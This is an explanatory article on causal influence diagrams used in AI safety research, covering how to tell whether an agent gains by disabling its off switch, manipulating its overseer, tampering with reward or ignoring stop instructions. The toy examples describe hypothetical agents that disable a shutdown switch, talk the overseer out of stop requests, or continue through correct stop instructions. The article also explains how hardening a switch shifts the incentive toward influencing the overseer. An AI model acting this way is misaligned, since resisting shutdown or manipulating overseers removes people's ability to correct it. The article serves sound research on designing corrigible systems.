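# Causal influence diagrams and agents' incentives over control and shutdown

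## What a causal influence diagram shows

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. It shows an agent's choices, the quantity the agent maximises, and the parts of the world that lie between the two, with arrows for cause and effect. An agent here is any system that picks actions to score well on some objective, such as a chess program or the algorithm behind a news feed. Decision analysts have drawn influence diagrams since the 1970s to help people choose well. Since about 2019, a group of researchers, many of them at DeepMind and the University of Oxford, has used a causal version to ask whether a system would gain by interfering with the people whose job is to correct it. They try to answer this from the system's objective and surroundings, before anyone trains it.

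AI safety researchers call this question corrigibility. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction: it lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and builds only new agents that behave the same way. They expect agents to resist correction by default, because an agent that maximises a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) will usually score higher if it keeps maximising that function than if it is shut down or given a new goal. Their test case is an agent with a shutdown button. Its utility function should make it shut down when someone presses the button, give it no reason to prevent the press, give it no reason to cause the press, make it build only successors that also obey shutdown commands,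 and otherwise let it do its ordinary task. They knew of no utility function that met all five requirements, and Nayebi (2026) still starts from the same list.

Soares and colleagues focus on incentives rather than added safeguards because a safeguard can leave an agent with a reason to get around it. If designers add a penalty for deception, for example, an agent that would gain from its programmers' false beliefs has a reason to look for ways of shaping those beliefs that the penalty's definition of deception misses. Soares and colleagues would prefer a design in which that reason never arises. *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise describes corrigible agents as those with "no incentives to manipulate, resist, or deceive their operators". Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, put more weight on obedience,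 meaning that the agent follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Both accounts depend partly on what the agent stands to gain, which can be studied theoretically.

### Nodes and arrows

The standard example comes from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). An algorithm picks posts to show a user, and its designers reward it for clicks. They want it to match the posts to the user's interests without feeding the user polarising material that makes their clicks easier to predict.

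The diagram has five nodes. *Posts* is a decision node, whose value the agent sets. *Clicks* is a utility node, and the agent's task is to maximise its expected value (in a diagram with several utility nodes, the agent maximises their expected sum). The other three are chance nodes, also called structure nodes, whose values the environment determines. They represent the user's original opinions, the algorithm's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after seeing the posts.

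Original opinions have arrows to the model and to the later opinions. The model has an arrow to posts. Posts have arrows to the later opinions and to clicks, and the later opinions have an arrow to clicks. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point.

An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision node represents information that the agent has when it decides, and many authors draw these "information links" with dotted lines. Missing arrows also carry meaning. For example, no arrow runs directly from the original opinions to posts, because the algorithm never sees those opinions and has to rely on its model of them.

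*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives a working rule for drawing arrows, which is that a directed path should lead from X to Y exactly when an outside change to X could affect Y. Whether a diagram follows this rule is a factual question that experiments can test. The modeller still has choices in drawing an accurate diagram, and can merge variables, split them or leave some out. For example, one node might represent the entire state of the world, including the piece of memory that holds the agent's reward function. A reader can see that the agent's actions might affect the reward function only in a finer diagram that gives it its own node.

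In the recommender's diagram, a notable path leads from posts through the user's later opinions to clicks. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the same mechanism. He said that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, changes the state of the world to get more reward, and that on social media "the state of the world in this case is your brain". Graphical criteria can be used to test such an observation by checking which paths the diagram contains.

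### From a drawing to a model

The graph alone leaves open how strongly, or even in which direction, one variable affects another. A structural causal model, a notion that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, supplies the detail. It consists of:

- the endogenous variables, which the modeller tracks;
- one exogenous variable for each of them, standing for whatever the model leaves out;
- a function for each endogenous variable, which computes its value from its parents in the graph and its own exogenous variable;
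- a probability distribution under which the exogenous variables are independent of one another.

All the randomness comes from the exogenous variables. Once these have values, the functions compute every other variable in the order of the arrows. The probability of an outcome is the total probability of the exogenous settings that lead to it.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. It cuts X off from its causes and changes only variables downstream of X. This differs from observing that X equals x. If the recommender chooses a political post, that choice is evidence about the user's original opinions because it depends on a model of them, but a post that an engineer sets to political by hand gives no such evidence.

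A soft intervention replaces the function for X with another function of the same inputs, so X still responds to its causes. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) describe a system that recommends a daily calorie intake from a fitness tracker's step count. Forcing the count to read 10,000 every day would make it uninformative. Installing firmware that makes the count more accurate is a soft intervention, and it would help the system give better advice.

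A structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") combines a causal influence diagram with exogenous variables, a distribution over them, and functions for every node except the decisions. The agent supplies the function for a decision node by choosing a policy, which maps what the agent observes, and any private randomness it uses, to a decision. Adding a policy turns the SCIM into an ordinary structural causal model, in which one can compute expected utility and work out what would have happened under an intervention. An optimal policy is any policy that achieves the highest expected utility. Because there may be several, some definitions of an incentive depend on what holds under all of them.

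Many SCIMs with different parameters can share the same graph. Researchers say that a diagram *admits* an incentive if at least one SCIM with that graph has it. If a diagram does not admit an incentive, no SCIM with that graph has it. Showing that a diagram admits an incentive is a weaker result, because a particular system with that graph may still lack it.

### Effects that travel through one variable

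To find out whether an agent gains by influencing a particular variable, we have to separate the decision's effect through that variable from its other effects. A nested counterfactual does this. In the recommender example, let D be the post, O the user's opinion after seeing it, and U the clicks. O_d is the opinion the user would have if the post had been d. U_{O_d} is then the clicks that the post actually shown would get if the user had the opinion that post d would have produced. Formally, U_{O_d}(ε) = U_o(ε) for each setting ε of the exogenous variables, where o = O_d(ε).

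Some made-up numbers help. Suppose a political post agitates the user, an apolitical post leaves the user calm, and clicks depend on both the post and the mood:

| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical post | 2 clicks | 3 clicks |
| Political post | 1 click | 5 clicks |

The political post agitates the user and earns 5 clicks. The apolitical post earns 2, so the optimal policy is to show the political one. The intervention do(D = apolitical) reduces clicks by 3, but it changes both the post shown and the user's opinion. The nested counterfactual changes only the opinion. It keeps the political post on the screen but gives the user the calm opinion that an apolitical post would have left, which reduces clicks by 4, to 1. A calm user clicks less on the political post than on the apolitical one, so the political post's advantage comes entirely from its effect on the user's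 opinion.

Carey and colleagues illustrate a nested counterfactual with a lecturer who may put a lecture online. Doing so affects test results both directly and through attendance. The nested counterfactual is the test result that would follow if the lecture were not put online but attendance still fell to what it would have been with the lecture online.

A drawback of this device is that the answer has to come from the functions in the model, because no single run of the recommender shows a political post to a user whom only an apolitical post has influenced. According to Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper on agent incentives, the statistician Philip Dawid objected in 2002 that deterministic functions force a modeller to specify relationships the modeller may know nothing about, and that the choice can change the answer to a counterfactual question. This objection matters most when someone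 wants a numerical answer. It matters less for conclusions of the "not admitted" kind, which hold for every choice of functions the graph permits.

### When one variable carries information about another

Some incentives concern what an agent would gain by knowing something. Analyzing them requires working out from the graph whether one variable can carry information about another, given what the agent already knows. The rule for this is d-separation, and a small graph from Pearl's work illustrates most of it. In that graph, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm causes the security company to call.

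Knowing the middle variable blocks a chain. In the chain from burglar to alarm to call, for example, a call is evidence of a burglar, but someone who already knows whether the alarm rang learns nothing more about burglars from the call.

The arrows from the burglar and the earthquake both point into the alarm, which makes the alarm a collider. Knowing about a collider, or about anything downstream of it such as the call, opens the path between its causes rather than closing it. Burglars and earthquakes are independent, so as long as nobody knows about the alarm, learning of one doesn't change the probability of the other. Once the alarm is known to have rung, a report of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely, because the earthquake already explains the noise.

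The third pattern is the fork, in which two variables share a cause. In the fitness tracker example, physical activity raises both the step count and the user's fitness. As in a chain, the count is therefore informative about fitness, but someone who knew the activity itself would learn nothing more from the count along that path.

Two variables are d-separated, given a set of known variables, if every path between them is blocked at some point. They are then independent, given those known variables, in any model with that graph. If some path stays open, they are d-connected, and at least one model with that graph makes them dependent. As with "admits", a graph can rule out a dependence but can't establish that there is one.

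### Problems with many decisions

A recommender that picks one post acts only once, but most reinforcement learning uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent acts repeatedly in a changing environment and the next state depends only on the current state and action. In their paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues draw such a process with three nodes for each time step: a state, an action and a reward. Each state has arrows to its reward and the next state, and each action has an arrow to the next state. A dotted information link runs from each state to the action at that time step. The usual state-transition diagram has a node for each possible state, whereas an influence diagram has a node for the state at each time step.

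This diagram assumes that the agent knows how the environment works. If it does not, the modeller adds an unobserved node for the unknown facts, with an arrow to every state whose transition depends on them, and a second unobserved node for unknown facts about the rewards. The modeller must also specify a prior probability for each possibility. The diagram then also needs information links from past states and rewards, because the agent can learn from them. If the agent sees only part of the world, for example through a camera, the modeller adds an observation node at each step and removes the links from the states to the actions.

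Much of the theory covers diagrams with a single decision. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues consider this enough for supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples; for bandit problems, where each choice earns its reward at once; and for a Markov decision process in which the one decision is the choice of a whole policy at the start. A modeller can also reduce several decisions to one by fixing the policies for the later ones. If an agent acts three times, for example, the modeller can write rules for the second and third actions, which turns those two nodes into chance nodes. Only the first action remains a decision, and the single-decision results apply to it. The answer then depends on the rules chosen, since the first action may be worth taking only because of what the agent does afterwards.

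### From giving advice to predicting behaviour

Influence diagrams and the concept of value of information are both older than their use in AI safety. Ronald Howard, a decision analyst, defined the value of information in 1966 as what a decision-maker gains by learning a fact before choosing. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* dates the invention of the diagrams to the mid-1970s, while *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006) dates their first use to 1973, in a model of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf. That model was meant to measure the value of information from the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The region had too many possible scenarios for a conventional decision tree, which needs a separate branch for each. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), a reprint of a 1984 text, presents the diagram as something a computer can process and a person without technical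 training can read.

The early diagrams did not catch on much in computer science. In a 2005 note also titled *Influence Diagrams*, Pearl attributes this to their lack of a formal basis for features that make graphs useful in automated reasoning, such as an explicit record of which variables are independent. The diagrams also had no settled causal meaning. In 1995, David Heckerman and Ross Shachter proposed the modest requirement that anything a decision affects must lie downstream of it in the graph.

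The 1995 requirement is too weak for studying incentives, as Everitt and colleagues show in *Agent Incentives* with a pair of small diagrams. In the recommender example, with its made-up numbers, the post fully determines the user's opinion, so one could delete the arrow from opinion to clicks, write clicks as a function of the post alone (5 for political, 2 for apolitical), and predict the same clicks under every policy. Both diagrams meet the requirement, but only the original shows that the algorithm gets clicks by changing the user's opinion. Dawid's functional influence diagrams of 2002, which added functions to the nodes, came close to what the analysis needs, and Carey and colleagues combined the pieces in 2020 under the name SCIM.

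The purpose of the graphs also changed. Earlier researchers mostly used them to find observations that a decision-maker could safely ignore, which speeds up the search for a good policy. The two 2019 papers and their successors use them to work out what a system will do when trained on an objective its designer has chosen. Carey and colleagues compare this with predicting that a pilot will move to a safe altitude. The prediction requires knowing the surroundings, since the safe altitude is different for a helicopter and an aeroplane, but it requires no knowledge of the pilot's brain beyond the assumption that the pilot is "smart enough" to do what serves the goal.

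In their paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues point out that a system whose training ended before deployment receives no reward while it works, so the utility node in its diagram doesn't represent a reward it is actually getting. They keep the node because, they argue, the system still acts as if it were maximising its training reward, and treating it this way predicts its behaviour. How far that holds for a given system is an empirical question. The analysis also assumes perfectly rational agents, which Everitt and colleagues concede in the 2019 paper on agent incentives is almost always unrealistic. A less capable recommender, for example, may never discover that agitated users click more, even though its diagram contains the path. They defend the assumption as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach.

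## Finding what an agent would gain by controlling its overseer or off switch

To check whether an agent would gain by interfering with human control, an analyst can work through its diagram in three steps.

1. Mark the nodes that human control depends on. These include anything that represents the overseer (their instructions, feedback or beliefs), the agent's objective (the stored reward function, for example, if it has its own node) and the off switch.
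2. Follow the arrows forward from the decision. A marked node is a concern if a directed path runs from the decision to that node and on to a utility node. Keep a separate list of marked nodes that lead to utility but that the decision cannot reach.
3. For the nodes on both lists, add functions and probabilities to the diagram, and compute what the agent would gain.

The first two steps need only the drawing, but the third needs a full structural causal influence model. An analyst can solve a small model by hand. For larger ones, *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python library that solves influence diagrams and analyses the incentives in them.

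### An off switch the agent can disable

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 if it runs until its job is done and 0 if someone stops it. With probability 0.3, its overseer will ask it to stop, and an off switch will then stop it. Before starting, and without knowing whether a request will come, the agent can disable the switch, which reduces its reward by 0.1.

The diagram has five nodes: the agent's action, the switch, the overseer's request, whether the agent keeps running, and utility. The action is the decision node. It has an arrow to the switch and, because disabling the switch directly reduces utility, an arrow to utility. The switch and the request each have an arrow to whether the agent keeps running, which has an arrow to utility. The path relevant to controlling the switch goes from action to switch to running to utility.

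| Situation | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| The agent leaves the switch alone | 0.7 |
| The agent disables the switch | 0.9 |
| The agent pays to disable the switch, but the switch works as if left alone | 0.6 |
| The agent leaves the switch alone, and no request ever comes | 1.0 |

The optimal policy is to disable the switch, since 0.9 is greater than 0.7. The third row is a nested counterfactual, which keeps the agent's actual action but sets the switch to the state it would have had under the other action. The agent still loses 0.1 and requests take effect again, so expected utility drops to 0.6. The difference between 0.9 and 0.6 comes entirely from the agent's influence on the switch, so the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on it.

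Everitt and colleagues introduced that term in *Agent Incentives*. Write U for total utility and X_d for the value that X would take if the decision were d. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d for which

E[U_{X_d} | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes]

in at least one situation that the agent might find itself in. The definition asks for a difference in either direction, so the alternative value of X may be better for the agent as well as worse.

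The overseer's request is a different matter. If the agent could set it directly, it would choose "no request", leave the switch alone and earn 1.0 instead of 0.9. The request therefore has positive *value of control*. Formally, X has positive value of control if

max over π of E_π[U] < max over π and g of E_π[U_g]

where π is a policy and g is a soft intervention on X. The agent nevertheless has no instrumental control incentive on the request, because nothing it does in this model changes whether the overseer asks. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, has a homelier case. A Mr Jones who cares about his grass would like to control the weather, but no decision of his affects it.

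Controlling the request is worth only 0.1 here because the agent can already disable the switch with little loss of utility. Suppose the designers made the switch so robust that disabling it reduced the agent's utility by 0.5. The agent would then leave the switch alone and expect a utility of 0.7, and controlling the request would be worth 0.3. Hardening the switch stops the agent from disabling it, but triples what the agent would gain by influencing the overseer.

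The second list is worth keeping because a diagram only approximates the world. Everitt and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on agent incentives, warn that an agent may find a way to influence a variable that its decision can't reach in the diagram. Value of control shows which variables the agent would gain from controlling if it found such a route. Their example is Super Mario, where someone showed that the right sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code. An agent playing for reward could in principle use such a sequence to rewrite its reward, which is a form of reward tampering.

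### Reading the answers off the graph

Both concepts have a graphical test. A single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. It admits positive value of control for X exactly when a directed path from X to a utility node remains after the analyst deletes every information link that an optimal agent could ignore.

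The deletion is necessary because a path from X to utility may run through the agent's own decision. In the fitness tracker example, where a system recommends a calorie intake from a step count, Everitt and colleagues add an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone. Arrows lead from the estimate to the recommendation and from the recommendation to fitness, forming a directed path. But the system already sees the step count, so the estimate adds no information and the system gains nothing by changing it.

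An observation is *requisite* if, given the decision and everything else the agent observes, it is d-connected to a utility node downstream of the decision. The test removes the links from observations that are not requisite. The step count is requisite because it gives information about fitness, so its link stays.

The test for instrumental control incentives needs no such step. Information links run from what the agent observes to its decision, and the graph has no cycles, so a path that starts at the decision never passes through one.

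An agent can therefore value control of a variable for a direct reason, as when more physical activity means more fitness, or for an informational one, as when better firmware makes the step count more accurate. Both can arise with an overseer. Suppose the agent in the switch example also sees a signal that is meant to show whether a stop request is coming but is currently pure noise. Even if the agent could not change the overseer's intentions, making the signal accurate would let it disable the switch only when a request was coming. Its expected utility would then rise from 0.9 to 0.97 (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9).

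Each test comes with a proof in two directions. Soundness means that if the graph fails the test, no model with that graph has the incentive. The proof for instrumental control incentives is short. If the graph has no directed path from the decision through X to utility, then either the decision has no path to X or X has no path to utility. In the first case, X_d equals X for every d, so replacing one with the other changes nothing. In the second, changing X doesn't change U. Either way, the two expectations in the definition are equal.

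If deleting the ignorable links leaves no directed path from X to utility, the agent gains nothing by controlling X. Whatever intervention the agent makes on X, some optimal policy in the altered model ignores all the non-requisite observations. Under that policy, X cannot affect utility, so the agent could follow the same policy without the intervention and achieve the same expected utility.

The test is also complete, meaning that if a graph passes it, at least one model with that graph has the incentive. Carey and colleagues prove this by building one. They take a path from the decision through X to a utility node, let every variable be 0 or 1, make each variable on the path copy the one before it, and set all other variables to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the optimal choice is 1, which earns a utility of 1. Giving X the value it would have had under the choice 0 reduces utility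 to 0.

The same copying trick works for value of control when the path from X to the utility avoids the decision. If X is 0 by default, an agent that could set it to 1 would gain 1 unit of utility. When the path runs through the decision, the model must include an observation that helps the agent decide, so that the agent gains by making it more informative.

In his Oxford thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) describes complete criteria as ones that rule out an incentive from the graph whenever that is possible. No other test that uses only the graph can therefore rule out more incentives than a complete criterion does. An analyst who suspects that a flagged incentive is harmless has to argue from the functions and probabilities.

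### Why a flagged incentive may be absent

The model in the completeness proof is deliberately artificial, and it may be nothing like the system on the analyst's desk.

If the overseer in the switch example never asks the agent to stop, the state of the switch no longer affects how long the agent runs, so the agent has no incentive to influence it. The diagram is the same, however, and still allows for such an incentive.

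An agent can also lose an incentive when it has another option it prefers. Suppose it can talk the overseer out of making requests, which lowers its utility by 0.05. The diagram now needs an arrow from the action to the request, and it admits instrumental control incentives on both the request and the switch. Persuasion gives the agent a utility of 0.95, more than disabling the switch does. Once the agent has persuaded the overseer, no request comes, so it doesn't matter whether the switch works. The agent therefore has an incentive on the request but none on the switch. An engineer who tested only for tampering with the switch would find none and might wrongly conclude that the agent tolerates oversight.

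The persuasion example also shows that a negative result depends on the diagram including every relevant way the agent can act on its overseer. The original diagram rules out an incentive to control the request, whatever numbers are used, only because it has no arrow from the action to the request. If the real agent can talk to its overseer, the conclusion about the agent is false even though the proof is still valid.

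The definition doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, either. In the original example the two expectations differ by 0.3, the probability of a stop request. If that probability were 0.001, they would differ by only 0.001, but the agent would still have the incentive.

An incentive also doesn't mean that the agent will act on it. If the probability of a request is instead 0.05, leaving the switch alone earns 0.95 and disabling it earns 0.9, so the optimal agent leaves it alone. It still has an instrumental control incentive on the switch, because it would earn 1.0 if the switch were disabled without the 0.1 penalty. The agent's choice depends on whether the probability of a request exceeds the penalty for disabling the switch. The graph contains neither number, so the third step of the procedure matters whenever the first two raise a concern.

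### Influence that serves no purpose

An agent can also affect a variable without gaining anything from the effect. Suppose designers give the agent a reward of 1 whether or not anyone stops it, plus a bonus of 0.2 for working quickly, and the fastest method happens to drain the off switch's power supply. Every optimal policy then disables the switch, even though the diagram has no path from the switch to utility and so admits neither an instrumental control incentive nor positive value of control for the switch.

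For cases like this, Carey defines an *impact incentive*, which covers an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence helps it gain utility or is only a side effect. An overseer who needs a working switch cares about both. The narrower concept is useful for determining whether the agent would have a reason to look for another way to disable the switch if the designers blocked the first. In the example, if they gave the switch its own battery, the agent would take its bonus and leave the switch working, because it has no reason to disable it. But an agent that earned more by staying on would look for a way to get around the battery.

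This distinction concerns what an agent's policy is useful for. That is close to the ordinary meaning of intention, though formal definitions add further conditions.

### What the earlier definitions got wrong

The current pair of concepts came out of two earlier attempts. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues defined an *intervention incentive*, which an agent has on any variable it would gain by controlling. This is the same as positive value of control. Carey and colleagues objected in 2020 that the definition includes events the agent cannot bring about. A chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move it could make would produce one, so a list of its intervention incentives would include some that don't affect how it plays.

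The 2019 paper partly anticipated this. It advised readers to treat an intervention incentive as a possible instrumental goal only if the variable was downstream of a decision. Otherwise, the agent could not influence the variable unless the model was inaccurate. But the definition itself did not make this distinction. The underlying quantity is sound, and *Agent Incentives* kept it, but calling it an incentive was a mistake.

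Carey and colleagues replaced it with a *control incentive*, which requires the decision to reach the variable. The difference in expected utility must appear in some situation with positive probability and for some alternative decision. Its graphical test is the one now used for instrumental control incentives. But the name could mislead. A reader told that an agent has no control incentive on a user's opinions, or on an off switch, could easily conclude that the agent will leave them alone, and the drained power supply shows that this doesn't follow. Everitt and colleagues added the word "instrumental" in 2021 to distinguish control that serves the agent's objective from control as a side effect.

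### Rewarding predicted clicks

An instrumental control incentive needs a path from the decision to the variable and another from the variable to utility, so a designer can remove the incentive by cutting either path. Everitt and colleagues describe a 2017 scheme by Stuart Armstrong that cuts each path in turn for a question-answering system rewarded when its answers prove correct. If a respected system says that a company will go bankrupt, it might scare off investors and make the answer true. The diagram therefore has a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward.

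Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle* uses a biased coin to decide whether people read the system's answer. On heads, they read it and the system gets a reward of 0 whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads it, and a machine later compares it with the facts and gives a reward of 1 or −1. The system gains nothing by using its answer to influence the world, because its reward depends on the world only when nobody reads the answer. The drawback is that people never get to use the answers that are scored.

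A recommender can't work this way because it is only useful if users see the posts, so the path from posts to the user's later opinions has to stay. Carey and colleagues instead cut the path from those opinions to the objective by replacing actual clicks with predicted clicks, which a separate model computes from the user's original opinions and the posts on offer. Later opinions then have no path to utility, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on them.

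The made-up click numbers from the recommender example illustrate the effect. An algorithm rewarded for actual clicks shows the political post, which agitates the user and gets 5 clicks, while the apolitical post would get 2. Suppose instead that the user starts out calm and the algorithm is rewarded for the clicks a calm user would make. It then shows the apolitical post, because a calm user would click 2 times on that post and only once on the political one. Agitating the user no longer increases the algorithm's reward.

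This works only if the predictions leave out the effect of changed opinions. Suppose the company trains its click model on ordinary records, in which users who began calm clicked five times on political posts because those posts had agitated them. The model will predict five clicks on political posts for the next calm user, so the algorithm will show political posts again. It will behave as the old algorithm did, even though the new diagram has no path from later opinions to utility.

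Carey and colleagues call this the problem of proxies, where an incentive on one variable can lead to the same decisions as an incentive on another. They suggest that the company could keep the effect out of the predictions by using a model that treats clicks on different posts as independent, or by training the model on data from users who each saw only one post.

Both remedies deal with influence that builds up over a series of posts, where one post changes how the user responds to the next. They help less when a post immediately changes the user's mood and gets the extra clicks itself, as in the made-up numbers. Data from users who saw one post each would still show five clicks on the political one. To remove that effect, the company would need another way to estimate how a user who stayed calm would have responded, because ordinary click records don't include that information.

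The algorithm must also be unable to influence the click model. The model has positive value of control, since the algorithm would get more reward if the model predicted more clicks. But it carries no instrumental control incentive as long as the company trains it separately, on data the algorithm did not influence, and then leaves it fixed. If the company instead keeps retraining the model on users who have already seen the algorithm's posts, and optimises the algorithm for its total reward over many rounds, the diagram contains a path from current posts through users' opinions to later click models and the rewards they assign. The diagram then once again admits an incentive to change users' opinions.

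## Checking whether an agent has reason to follow instructions

An agent with no reason to tamper with its overseer or its off switch may still ignore what the overseer tells it. Whether it follows an instruction depends on how much the instruction helps it score well on its objective.

Suppose an agent is partway through a task and can continue or stop. Continuing is harmful with probability 0.3. It is worth −2 to the agent if harmful and 1 if not, while stopping is worth 0. The agent cannot see whether continuing is harmful, but a human tells it to continue or stop, and the human is right 90% of the time whether or not continuing is harmful.

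The diagram has four nodes. Harm has arrows to the instruction and to utility, the instruction has an information link to the decision, and the decision has an arrow to utility.

| The human says | How often | Probability of harm | Expected utility of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.34 | 0.79 | −1.38 |
| Continue | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

The best policy is to obey, which earns 0.57 on average. An agent that never heard the instruction would do best by always continuing, which earns 0.1 (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2). Hearing the instruction therefore raises the average by 0.47.

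Everitt and colleagues call an observation *material* if deleting its information link lowers the highest expected utility the agent can achieve. The *value of information* extends this to variables the agent doesn't yet observe:

value of information of X = (best expected utility with a link from X to the decision) − (best expected utility without it)

If this agent could see the harm directly, it would stop exactly when it should and earn 0.7, so seeing the harm would add another 0.13. The definition excludes anything downstream of the decision, because an agent can't observe the results of a choice before making it.

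A policy *responds* to X if setting X from outside would change the decision in at least one situation. Formally, D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some value x and some assignment ε of values to the exogenous variables. X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. Here, the instruction has a response incentive because the only optimal policy is to obey. The harm has one too, even though the agent never sees it, because changing the harm can change the instruction.

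A variable can have positive value of information but no response incentive if information about it can't reach the agent. Carey and colleagues give the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. Knowing the altitude would help the pilot, but nothing the pilot does can depend on it.

### Two tests on the graph

Both concepts have a graphical test for diagrams with one decision. To find out whether a diagram admits positive value of information for X, where X is not downstream of the decision:

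1. Draw an arrow from X to the decision if there isn't one already.
2. Check whether X is now requisite, meaning that a path from it to a utility node downstream of the decision stays open when the decision and the agent's other observations are known.

Observing X can raise the agent's expected utility in at least one model with that graph if X is requisite, and in none if it is not.

To find out whether the diagram admits a response incentive on X:

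1. Delete the links from observations that aren't requisite, as in the test for value of control. The result is the *minimal reduction* of the diagram.
2. Look for a directed path from X to the decision in the minimal reduction.

In the example, a path runs from the instruction back to harm, then on to utility. Harm is a fork on this path and the agent does not observe it, so the path is open and the information link stays. The diagram therefore admits response incentives on both the instruction and the harm.

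Now suppose the designers give the agent a utility of 1 for continuing and 0 for stopping, whether or not it does harm. This removes the arrow from harm to utility. The only path left from the instruction to utility runs through the decision, which the test treats as known, so the path is blocked. The instruction is therefore nonrequisite, and the minimal reduction has no path from it to the decision. The agent has no reason to follow the instruction, however reliable the human is.

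An observation can be requisite even if it is uninformative by itself. Suppose the human sends the instruction in code, and the agent also sees the key, which the human picked by flipping a coin. The key is independent of the harm, but the coded message is a collider because it depends on both the key and the human's judgement about the harm. Seeing the message therefore opens a path from the key to utility. Everitt and colleagues build a model much like this to prove that their value-of-information test is complete.

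An earlier proof, published by Nielsen and Jensen in 1999, wrongly assumed that any observation carrying information about utility must be worth having. This is wrong because an observation can change the odds without changing which action is best.

### When the agent ignores the human anyway

If the prior probability of harm in the example is 0.01 instead of 0.3 and nothing else changes, the probability of harm given a stop instruction is only about 0.083 (0.009 / 0.108), because most stop instructions are now false alarms. Continuing is then worth about 0.75 and stopping is worth 0, so the agent continues whatever the human says. The graph is unchanged, so it still admits a response incentive, but this model doesn't have one.

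If the probability of harm is p, continuing is worth 1 − 3p, so the agent should stop only when p is above one third. With a human who is right 90% of the time, the instruction affects the decision only if the prior probability of harm is between about 5% and 82%. The agent always continues below that range and always stops above it. At a prior of 1%, the human would have to be right more than 98% of the time for the agent to follow the instruction. Alternatively, the designers could raise the penalty for harm from 2 to more than 11.

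The agent is right to ignore the human here by its own objective, because it earns 0.97 by always continuing and 0.889 by obeying. This is dangerous if its estimate of the probability of harm is wrong. If the true probability is 0.3 but the agent acts on 0.01, it will continue through every stop instruction, and about four in five of those instructions will be correct.

Better evidence can have the same effect as a low prior. Suppose the prior is 0.3 again, and the agent has a sensor that detects harm correctly 95% of the time, with errors independent of the human's. If the human says stop and the sensor shows no harm, the probability of harm is about 0.17, so the agent continues. If the human says continue and the sensor shows harm, the probability is about 0.48, so the agent stops. The agent therefore always follows the sensor, and its expected utility is 0.635. The instruction is still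 requisite in the graph because the sensor can be wrong, but it doesn't increase expected utility in this model. If the agent could observe harm directly, the instruction would also become nonrequisite, because observing harm would block the path from the instruction to utility.

*What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an observation could be worth in a decision tree when the payoffs are left open. It fixes the tree, its probabilities and what the decision-maker can tell apart, and finds the largest factor by which extra information could multiply the expected payoff. For a buyer who faces a good car or a lemon with equal probability, an inspection can at most double it. The bound requires payoffs of zero or more, so it doesn't cover the example above, where an instruction raises expected utility from 0.1 to 0.57. Computing the factor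 is hard in general. Even for a decision-maker who forgets nothing, deciding whether perfect information reaches a given factor is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large tree.

### Responding is not obeying

An agent can have a response incentive on an instruction without obeying it, because the incentive only requires the agent's decision to change with the instruction. For example, if the payoffs for continuing were swapped, the agent would earn 1 when continuing does harm and −2 when it doesn't. With the human as reliable as before, the agent's best policy would be to continue when told to stop, since harm is then likely, and to stop when told to continue.

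Everitt and colleagues suggest that designers may want a system to have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button, so that it shuts down when asked. Their definition guarantees only that the system will react to the button in some way. To get obedience, the designers also need stopping to be the best option whenever the human asks for it. Write pa for everything the agent observes, including the instruction. Then for every pa that can occur in which the human says stop, and for every other decision d, they need

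E[U | do(D = stop), pa] > E[U | do(D = d), pa]

The inequality is strict because, if obeying and disobeying tied, some optimal policies would disobey. It also has to hold separately for each combination of observations. In the sensor example, it holds when the sensor shows harm but fails when the sensor doesn't, so the agent disobeys some stop instructions.

An agent that always stopped would satisfy this condition while ignoring instructions, so a useful design must also satisfy a matching inequality for the instruction to continue. When the instruction reaches the agent by a single route, a design that meets both conditions must have a response incentive on the instruction. Checking the graph first can therefore rule out a design before anyone estimates a probability.

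The inequality applies only when the human says stop. An agent that could persuade the human never to give that instruction would meet the condition trivially, so the analyst still has to check for an instrumental control incentive on the instruction.

### The same test for fairness

A university that predicts applicants' grades may want its system not to respond to race or gender. In 2017, Kusner and colleagues defined a decision as counterfactually fair if it would stay the same when a sensitive attribute was changed. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive. The designer can therefore use the same test as for an instruction, but wants there to be no path in the diagram.

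In the example, the system sees each applicant's gender and high school. Race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects education and later grades. Gender affects none of these, so the minimal reduction drops the link from gender to the prediction but keeps the path from race through high school to the prediction. Hiding the high school from the system removes that path but also gives race positive value of information, so the system would start to discriminate if it later gained access to race through some correlated input.

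### Agents that make several decisions

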